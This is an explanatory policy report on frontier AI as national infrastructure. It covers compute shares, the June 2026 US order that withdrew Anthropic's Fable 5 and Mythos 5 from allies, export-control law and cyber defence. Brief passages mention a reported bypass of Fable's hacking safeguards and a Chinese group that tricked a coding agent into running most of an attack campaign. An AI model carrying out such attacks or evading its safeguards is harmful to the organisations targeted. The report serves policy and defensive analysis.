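# Frontier AI as critical national infrastructure: sovereign compute and shared capability among allied democracies

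## What frontier AI, compute and critical infrastructure mean

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, analyse documents, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies in the United States and China make them, and other countries mostly use them as customers. In June 2026, a US government order cut allied countries off from two such models, which gave their governments a practical reason to ask what they could keep running without American consent. The answer depends on how a model is built and where it runs.

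### Training, inference and weights

A model starts as a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. Training is the computation that gives them useful values. The developer feeds the model text, code and images, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. Leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) in runs that can last more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field. The trained numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model, which is called inference. Compute means the specialised chips needed for training and inference, along with the data centres and power that support them.

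Abecassis, Barry and colleagues point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that inference costs rise with the number of users. A training run, however, costs the same for a country of five million people as for one of fifty million, so a small state may well be able to run a very good model for its public services but have no hope of training one.

An agency that runs a country's public hospitals might want a model to draft discharge letters from patient notes. If it picks a closed model, the developer keeps the weights. The agency's software sends each set of notes over the network to machines outside the agency's control, which send back a letter, and the agency pays by the amount of text. The agency gets the newest model without buying chips, but it would have nothing to keep using if the developer withdrew the service.

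Or the agency can download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy and run, and put it on its own machines. The largest models whose developers still disclose a size have around a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Getting enough chips is harder, because the weights have to sit in the chips' own memory for the model to answer quickly. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip generally used for comparison, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one working copy fills about thirteen H100s before it handles any requests. No foreign company can then switch the model off remotely, but the agency has to find its own engineers and spare parts, and the model doesn't improve after the download.

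Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, developers released 45 through network access, the most common type of release. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common.

### The layers a state might want to control

The model is only one of the things the hospital agency depends on. Suppose the government builds a data centre outside the capital and the agency moves its letter-drafting there. The table shows who might control each layer.

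| Layer | What it contributes | Who controls it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity for the chips and their cooling | The domestic grid operator |
| Chips | The calculations themselves | A US company designs them and a Taiwanese factory makes them |
| Data centre | Building, cooling and network links | The state |
| Cloud software | Divides the chips among users, stores data, decides who may log in | A US hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies |
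| Model | Turns notes into letters | A US developer, which keeps the weights |
| Application | The screen the doctor sees, and the link to patient records | A domestic software firm |
| Law | Rules on who may sell, use or read what | The home parliament, and also the US government for the chips, the cloud software and the model |

Sovereign compute, in the strict sense, is compute that a state can keep using, and assign to its own priorities, without another state's consent. Most of what politicians call sovereign compute falls short of this. A data centre may stand on home soil and draw domestic power, but an order from Washington to the cloud company or the developer could still stop the service it runs. Dependence on foreign chips is a slower problem, because installed chips would go on working and the state would have trouble only when it wanted replacements.

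Real projects show the same mixture. As of 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI's list of large AI installations included a one-gigawatt campus planned for France in 2028. Epoch AI listed the French developer Mistral as the user, and the American company Nvidia was to supply about 500,000 chips. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 was to build a five-gigawatt campus and operate it with several US companies.

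Seven layers is a coarse division of the AI supply chain, which *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) splits into 14 layers and 137 elements, down to helium. For each country, the report records both what its companies supply and what happens on its territory, and the two can differ a lot. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but production and operations in Switzerland account for only one. Vietnam's companies hold one, and its territory hosts four. Neither kind of link gives a government control by itself. National strategies mostly overlook this detail. In the 117 policy documents used for the count, about a third of all references go to four elements (public subsidy, standards bodies, rules on where data sits, and national datasets), and a third of the 137 elements never come up. A government that plans only for the elements these documents mention will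 miss some of its dependencies and possibly some of its leverage.

The United States also depends on one company in Taiwan, TSMC, to fabricate almost every leading AI chip, though Stanford HAI notes that TSMC's US expansion began operating in 2025.

### Who has the compute and who makes the models

The most often quoted figures give the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled data on large clusters, groups of AI chips that work together as one machine, and totaled their performance by the country where each was located in March 2025. Abecassis and colleagues use the same shares and add 5% for the European Union. *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, puts the American share at almost three-quarters. Both repeat figures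 from the same dataset, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

The dataset is also incomplete. Abecassis and colleagues chart roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents (units of compute equal to one H100) in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. These total about 1.4 million, while Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million. If the chart uses the same kind of cluster count as the dataset, as seems likely, the listed clusters make up less than a tenth of world capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* shows China's share doubling to about 40% between 2019 and 2022, but leaves open whether the rise was real or a result of low coverage. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese totals as lower bounds for similar reasons.

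A newer estimate uses customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the last stage of manufacture, so these records can show where the chips go next. On that basis, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026). The same article gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of performance is lower because its chips are weaker on average.

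Customs records also miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its Chinese figures and judges that they are unlikely to close much of the gap with the American cloud companies. So the older 75% figure still looks about right for the United States, and China's share is probably between 10% and 15%.

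US allies have little AI computing power by any method of counting. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the developer Anthropic. In June 2026, Winter-Levy and two co-authors reported no major operational concentration of AI chips on public record in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

Frontier developers are more concentrated still. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, place them in two countries only, the United States and China, as of 30 July 2026. Their test asks whether a company with its headquarters in the country has trained a model above the line in a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, which is 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both make general-purpose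 models, and both fall short on outside estimates of their training compute. The line measures effort, and a clever developer might get more ability out of less computation, but nobody has offered a better public test that would put a third country on the list. An advanced economy in this position is a middle power in the sense that writers on AI policy give the term. (Schwab and colleagues stretch it to include countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft rules matter beyond their borders.)

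A looser count by Stanford HAI spreads the credit more widely, attributing 50 notable models in 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea and one each to France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. A model counts as notable if Epoch AI's curators find it worth recording, for example because it is highly cited, and a country gets credit if at least one author is at an institution there.

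A country's share of the world's AI compute shows how much of it falls under that country's grid and courts, but not who owns the chips or who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting machines in every country. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* explains that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, and Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably goes to other users. A country could therefore double its share without getting any closer to a frontier model, while a hospital agency in a country with no AI data centre can start using a closed model tomorrow.

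Counting sites is a worse way to measure compute capacity. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China has three of the sixty or so largest, but those sixty hold only about 27% of deployed AI compute. They also vary greatly in capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, yet each counts as one site. None of these measures shows whether a government could still use the chips during a dispute with the country that supplied them.

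### Critical infrastructure and the four aims of sovereignty

Critical national infrastructure means the assets and services whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy or essential services. Electricity grids and water supply are the standard examples. Whether a technology qualifies depends on the consequences of losing it, not on how advanced it is. If the hospital agency's model disappeared, doctors would go back to typing their own letters, so the model is only a convenience. If hospitals had also used the model to schedule operating theatres and let go the staff who used to do it, surgery would stop, and the model would arguably be critical. Legal designation as critical infrastructure is a further step that brings specific duties.

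*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. It compares this to air power, where a state that buys foreign combat aircraft and cannot build its own will always rely on a foreign partner. It proposes measuring sovereignty by the shares of a country's compute and of its frontier models that come from sovereign sources. These shares can mislead because an AI service depends on every layer beneath it. A state could score well on both and still lose its service because it relies on foreign cloud software, which neither share counts.

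*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) finds that governments use "sovereignty" to mean at least four different things: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outsiders, and recognition by other states. Amid this confusion, companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, data centres and language models, and Yew and colleagues worry that these companies will end up defining the term. When choosing between policies, it is more useful to ask what the state wants to gain, and in that sense "sovereignty" usually covers four aims.

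Continuity of service means that a health agency can still produce hospital letters if a foreign supplier stops providing its service. An open-weight model on the agency's own machines would ensure this, though with somewhat lower quality. Control of data concerns who can read patient notes and under which country's law. A foreign company's "sovereign cloud" may help with control by keeping the records inside the country, but it doesn't ensure continuity because the company can still end the service.

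Bargaining power is the ability to make a cut-off damaging for whoever orders it. Taiwan has a good deal of it through TSMC, even though it has no frontier developer. The fourth aim, industrial growth, is about firms, jobs and tax revenue. According to Yew and colleagues, Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy presents domestic infrastructure as the only way for the country to stay competitive. A subsidised data centre that rents all its chips to an American developer might serve that aim quite well without improving the hospital agency's position.

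The aims can also conflict. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness: a state that adopts foreign frontier models risks data theft, bad terms and withdrawal of service, while a state that holds back falls behind in productivity and military strength. For many uses, the choice is less stark. The hospital agency could use a closed model every day and keep an open-weight one ready in case it lost access. The description is more accurate where the second-best model is not good enough, as may be true in cyber defence.

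A middle power can designate AI as critical infrastructure, pay for national compute, hold open-weight models as a fallback, or negotiate guaranteed access to American models. It can share capability with allies through Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), AUKUS (the defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) or NATO, and it can join them in building a frontier model. It can also accept dependence on the United States and spend the money on something else.

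## How a foreign government or company can cut off access

Anyone who uses a closed model over a network needs permission from both the developer and the government whose laws bind the developer. Until June 2026, only the developer's permission had mattered in practice for customers in allied countries.

### The June 2026 order

On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

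At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for providing access without one, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, says the company had 90 minutes to comply. The requirement covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff, with no exemption for allies.

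American customers could lawfully have kept both models, but they lost them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could not reliably tell a Canadian engineer in Seattle from an American one, for example. The only sure way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone, and Anthropic did so within hours. Its older models kept running. A hospital agency that had started drafting its letters with Fable 5 that week would have lost the model on Friday night, but one still using an older model would have been unaffected. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

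The stated reason was a report that researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards on cybersecurity. Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, dropping the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable stayed blocked. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with an extra filter, which also stops more harmless requests than before.

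Accounts of who regained Mythos, and when, do not agree. The table gives the version that fits the evidence best.

| Who | Which model | When it came back |
|---|---|---|
| Some early testers, including the security firm Dragos and Cisco | Mythos Preview, an earlier version | They never lost it |
| US organisations on the Commerce Department's list | Mythos 5 | After the letter of 26 June |
| The general public, worldwide | Fable 5 | 1 July |
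| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5, without the newer version 5.1 | By 10 September |

Early testers of the Mythos preview kept their access, probably because Lutnick's first letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the return of Mythos 5 to 30 June, whereas Anthropic ties it to the approval of 26 June and adds that on 30 June it was still working with the government on access for foreign partners. The dates differ because listed American organisations had permission from 26 June, while the legal bar was lifted for everyone else on 30 June. Lifting the bar did not itself provide access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that on 1 July a European Commission spokesman was still looking forward to more talks about getting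 Mythos.

ENISA and Anthropic had agreed on access in early June, before the order. ENISA got the model three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that this access did not include the latest version. The controls had ended by the end of June, so the order accounts for less than three weeks of the wait.

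### The legal basis, and why lawyers dispute it

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they go to foreigners. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed regulations. The bureau usually publishes a new rule and allows time for public comment, but it can skip both steps by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, mostly about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive*. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign person, making it broader than any previously known.

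Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds that Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep exports away from the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China and Russia. The order also covered a hospital in Norway, which fits poorly with that regulation's purpose.

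A harder problem is whether anything left the United States. When someone in Paris sends a prompt to Fable, the weights stay on the company's servers and a reply comes back. The regulations also treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls the government's reading "a considerable stretch". Three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, all still on the bureau's website, also treat remote use of cloud software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the bureau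 power over remote access, which suggests that the House thought the bureau lacked it.

The government could reply in two ways. The first is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a rival who sends a model enough questions can train a copy on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that a skilled engineer can, with much labour, work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations leave finished programs out of the deemed-export rule. The second reply looks stronger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might then be an export. This would justify blocking some answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if the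 developer's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legal doubt about the order gives an ally less protection than it appears to. Anthropic complied the same evening even though it thought the order was mistaken, and a court victory months later would not have helped anyone who needed the model in June.

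### The security case and the allies' complaint

The case for the order starts from Anthropic's own claims. The company writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. If the filters fail, a hostile intelligence service can rent that ability through a front company in any friendly country, so a ban limited to hostile countries would not stop it. Rozenshtein reports the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In that version, a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the bypass, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the government turned to export law as a last resort. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*,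 blames the fact that American officials have no standard process for judging such a risk and no proportionate remedy once they find one.

Anthropic contests the facts. Its tests found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could reproduce what the report described. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a statute with clear procedures. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. It had already clashed with Anthropic over military contract terms, after which President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought the company had invited it by advertising its model as dangerous. The stated trigger does not easily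 explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, because its users were partners Anthropic had already approved, who did not need a way around Fable's filters.

The allies mostly did not dispute the risk, but they objected that the restrictions treated a British bank the same as a Chinese intelligence service and came without notice or published criteria. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. More than a hundred senior American and allied cyber experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions, arguing that they weakened the common defence. A G7 summit in France that month did not resolve the dispute.

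In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the popular view that the loss of access was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Christakis is probably right about the motive, since Americans also lost the models and Washington asked the allies for nothing in return. But an agency that loses its model is equally harmed whatever the motive, and listed American organisations were the first to regain access.

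### From country tiers to the November 2026 chip rule

An earlier American scheme did distinguish allies from rivals. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access to advanced chips, while countries under American arms embargoes faced a near-total ban. All other countries, including several allies that protested, could import only a capped amount of computing power. The framework also put model weights under export control for the first time. This control applied to closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold California's law now uses, but not to open weights.

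In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, although most accounts say it rescinded it then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that most of the rule was formally removed only in November 2026. A control on closed weights was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, but it was not enforced, and Lutnick did not rely on it. It would have been of little use to him anyway, because Fable's weights were not being moved. Such a control applies to a developer who ships weights to a data centre abroad or employs foreigners with access to them.

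Even the top tier came with no guarantee about remote use of a model. Under the tier system, a government could at least look up its position on a published list, but no such list existed in June 2026.

Withholding chips is a slower way to apply pressure because it affects only replacements and expansion. The rule that replaced the framework took effect on 19 November 2026.

One part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where the Commerce Department sees a risk that chips will be diverted elsewhere. It also restores earlier requirements for several groups of countries that the department already treated as higher risk. None of the five belongs to NATO or Five Eyes, though Thailand is a US treaty ally. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement if the seller reports the transaction.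 An American hyperscaler can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, which pushes the country towards foreign-owned compute on its own soil.

The other part covers remote access to chips in data centres anywhere. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 is rated at just under 16,000 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, which is a small cluster by current standards. Linked data centres count as one. An owner who begins to rent that much capacity to a Chinese company after the sale also needs a licence for the change of use, and those who were already doing so have 90 days to get one.

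According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round the limits on shipments by renting machines in third countries. A state-owned data centre in Norway can still buy its chips, but Washington now has a say in whom it serves, so the centre falls short of sovereign compute in the strict sense. The rule also avoids the legal trouble of the June letter because it restricts the sale of the chip according to what the owner will do with it, rather than treating remote use as an export.

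### American clouds abroad

US government orders bind large American cloud providers abroad as well as at home. Customers could buy Fable directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and the shutdown ended access through all of them. Storing data in Europe would have made no difference, because the order's restrictions depended on who the user was. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so an order against cloud services in general would do far more damage than one against two models.

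To reassure European customers, Microsoft promised in its European Digital Commitments to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the London defence think tank RUSI. The promise has some value because threatening in advance to sue makes such an order harder to give. But it would protect a hospital only if the service kept running during the case, and a company facing criminal penalties might not risk keeping it on.

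### Companies' own choices

Developers can also withhold a model without being ordered to. Under managed access, they release it only to users whom they or a government have approved. The best-known case is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, which began in April 2026 with about 50 partners using Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by 2 June, when Anthropic announced about 150 more places. OpenAI runs similar tiers for security work, and the European Commission had access to one of OpenAI's restricted models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, while it waited for Mythos.

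RUSI accepts several of the good reasons for giving defenders access first, and asks who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what an applicant can do after a refusal. At present the companies decide case by case. A state outside the programme loses nothing it had, but its banks and power companies have to wait for a tool that others are already using to find vulnerabilities in the same software.

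Governments can influence who gets access to a model without issuing an order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI did this at the government's request and described it as a short-term step. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary arrangement in which officials see new models before anyone else, and the threshold for including a model is classified. An excluded ally has fewer options under such a request than it had under the June letter, because there is no licence to apply for and no order to challenge.

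In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Customers keep the models they have, but a government that had planned on regular upgrades must wait, and it has no one in Washington to lobby about the delay. Financial trouble could also interrupt supply. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an industry that borrows far ahead of its earnings, in which a developer might be sold or close. Beijing could also restrict future releases of Chinese models.

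### Is frontier AI a chokepoint?

Most writers on the episode have in mind the theory of "weaponised interdependence", which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published in 2019. They argue that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with domestic institutions able to use it, can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Their main examples were the messaging system that banks use for international payments and the infrastructure of the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI and conclude that the June order "was a chokepoint being closed".

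This describes the mechanism well. One supplier under one jurisdiction provided Fable and Mythos, and a single letter took them off the market in an evening. It is less clear how tight the chokepoint was. Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's models stayed on sale, and Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable did. The loss was serious mainly in cyber defence, where Mythos arguably had no close substitute, though it had been out for only three days.

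The theory is mainly about coercion, which does not describe this case well. The US government demanded nothing from the French or British governments. Anthropic made the concessions, promising to work with the US government on standards and releases. If the letter coerced anyone, it coerced an American company, and the effect on foreign users was incidental.

There is also some basis for the panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and after the episode it promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse. An ally might reasonably wonder what other information could reach Washington the same way. There is no public evidence that Washington has used this channel to monitor friendly governments.

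Farrell and Newman's theory also implies that states that lose access will look for alternatives. The evidence so far is mixed. France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it was replacing software from the American company Palantir with a French product, but Palantir does not make frontier models and the decision was probably under way before the order. Meanwhile, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, while Fable was still unavailable, and ENISA continued negotiating for access to Mythos all summer. European governments seem to want an alternative to American AI while keeping their access to it.

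A closed model is more like GPS than like software a user can copy, because the user receives the output but never holds the system that produces it. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe spent heavily on its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Open-weight models are more like strong encryption, which the United States placed under export controls in the 1990s. Those controls failed because anyone could copy the software and publish the methods.

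## Whether frontier AI is critical infrastructure, and what legal designation would do

Neither the United Kingdom nor the European Union lists frontier AI among its critical sectors, although both now list the data centres that run it. Both also list space, partly because phone networks, ships and ambulances rely on satellite navigation. Whether listing frontier AI would have helped anyone in June 2026 depends on what a listing allows a government to order and who would have to comply.

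### How governments test for criticality

A note by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Designating UK data centres as critical national infrastructure*, reproduces the official British definition of critical national infrastructure. The definition covers major harm to essential services and significant harm to national security, defence or the functioning of the state. Officials grade the harm by its effects on essential services, the economy and life, according to CIPedia's *Criticality Scale*.

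In *The CNI Knowledge Base*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cyber security, sets out the procedure in five steps. A department first maps the essential functions in its sector, then finds the systems that provide each one and judges what would happen in the sector if a system failed. Next it traces the organisations and other systems that each system depends on, and finally it looks for effects on other sectors. A health department would begin with surgery and work back to software, so AI would be included only if an essential function depended on it.

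The EU's legal tests are in Article 7 of the *CER directive* (2022), on the resilience of critical entities. It requires governments to consider how many users rely on a service, how far other sectors depend on it, how severe and how long a disruption could be, how large an area it could affect, how much of the market the provider holds, and whether alternatives are available. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on applying these criteria do not bind member states, so two countries could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same cloud company.

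Both systems are essentially based on severity, the number of dependents, the speed of harm and the availability of substitutes. Neither lists speed separately, but it determines how long an operator has to find a substitute. A hospital can manage for days without its payroll software, but an operating theatre can go without power for only a few seconds.

### Applying the tests to each layer

"AI infrastructure" covers things that do very differently on these tests.

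| What fails | Severity | Dependents | Speed of harm | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre | High if it hosts hospital or payment systems | Every customer in the building | Minutes | A second site, if the customer has paid for one |
| A cloud service | High | Thousands of organisations across sectors | Minutes | Few at short notice, since moving can take months |
| A closed model served over a network | Low for most uses so far, higher in cyber defence | Many, mostly for convenience | Access goes at once, harm builds slowly | Other models the same day, except at the very top |
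| AI inside a power grid or hospital | Depends on the task | The patients or households served | Seconds to weeks | Staff and older software, if the operator kept them |

Data centres most easily qualify as critical infrastructure. During a heatwave in July 2022, two data centres serving one NHS trust failed, according to the UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper on its new cyber law. Most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology costs. Neither site could back up the other because the same heat affected both. The market is also concentrated, with ten operators taking 80% of the industry's British revenue and controlling two-thirds of its live capacity.

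The argument is weaker for the data centres that matter most to frontier AI. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, treats AI data centres as a separate type, specialised for the heavy computation of AI development. If such a site in Northumberland spent all its time training models for an American developer, its loss would cost the developer a great deal of money but would not disrupt British hospitals. Losing an outwardly identical site that ran inference for those hospitals could disrupt them.

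More users depend on cloud services than on any single building, and a customer who has built software around one large provider's tools can't quickly move it elsewhere. British law already regulates cloud providers for this reason, though more lightly than power companies.

The June outage is the only real test so far of losing a model served over a network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the withdrawn models into their production work stopped mid-task. Public accounts describe interrupted work but mention no hospital that cancelled operations or grid that lost power. However, the outage is weak evidence of what a longer or wider one would do, because few organisations had had time to depend on Fable. Losing every American model at once would be much harsher, and nobody has measured what would fail.

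AI used in a hospital or a power grid is as critical as the task it performs. In June 2024, hackers attacked a company that provided pathology services to the NHS. Hospitals postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and the attack contributed to a patient's death, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, an official guide to the legislation. The laboratory was neither unusually advanced nor especially large, but it was critical because hospitals couldn't replace it quickly. Hospitals could become just as dependent on a model that schedules operating theatres. In a grid, a model that balanced supply and demand minute by minute would be critical as soon as it was deployed, while one that summarises maintenance reports is only a convenience.

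These results favour designating the function as critical and leaving the technology out of the definition, since a function such as the hospital's theatre scheduling is critical whether a person, a spreadsheet or Fable performs it.

### Cyber defence, the strongest case for frontier access

Cyber defence is the likeliest exception, because a defender may need a model at least as good as the attacker's.

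In March 2026 the NCSC reported on how well AI could attack a simulated company network. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, had given seven models a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 14 hours. A second scenario involved industrial control systems. *Frontier AI Accelerates Cyber Attacks* reports that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 18 of the 32 steps by itself at a cost of £65 per run. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the best early-2026 model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier.

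The NCSC found that no model finished the attack. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at operations that required managing several processes at once. They were also noisy, which made them fairly easy to detect.

The first of those limits lasted about four months. By July, in a British and American test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, the strongest closed models used for comparison completed a 32-step simulated network in six or seven out of ten attempts.

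All of this measures attack, and showing that allies need access takes a further argument. Attackers can rent a closed model through an ordinary account or download an open one, whatever Washington decides about allies. A state-sponsored Chinese group took the first route in 2025, when it tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a campaign against about thirty organisations. A defender who obeys the law can't get around an export order in these ways, so an allied country could face attacks by a model that its own cyber agency is barred from using.

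There is some direct evidence that defenders gain. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June 2026 that the latest models were finding flaws inside the British government that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find. A year earlier, Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that was known only to attackers, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. The results of Project Glasswing also suggest that defenders gain.

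Organisations can receive these gains without having the model themselves. When Big Sleep found the SQLite flaw, a hospital in Norway got the benefit through a software update and needed no AI. But no foreign company will look for flaws in the hospital's own configuration or in software written specially for it. So access to the model matters a lot to a national cyber agency and to companies that write widely used software, but much less to everyone who installs their updates.

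Research on under-resourced defenders supports part of this. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on Murphy and Stone's work on "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems with too few staff. AI makes their attackers stronger, and they can't make use of the AI tools that might protect them. Woodward and Rogoyski extend the idea to states, arguing that a country cut off from frontier AI by price, infrastructure or another government's decision is also on the trailing edge. The comparison is limited, because a small hospital with unsupported software and one overworked administrator would still be on the trailing edge if it had Mythos. It would still need staff to act on what the model found.

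### Why basic security still matters more for most operators

Most recorded intrusions did not require a frontier model. Even the 2025 campaign used simple, largely open-source tools and succeeded against only a few of its roughly thirty targets. AI-run campaigns have so far targeted unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, which defenders already know how to fix.

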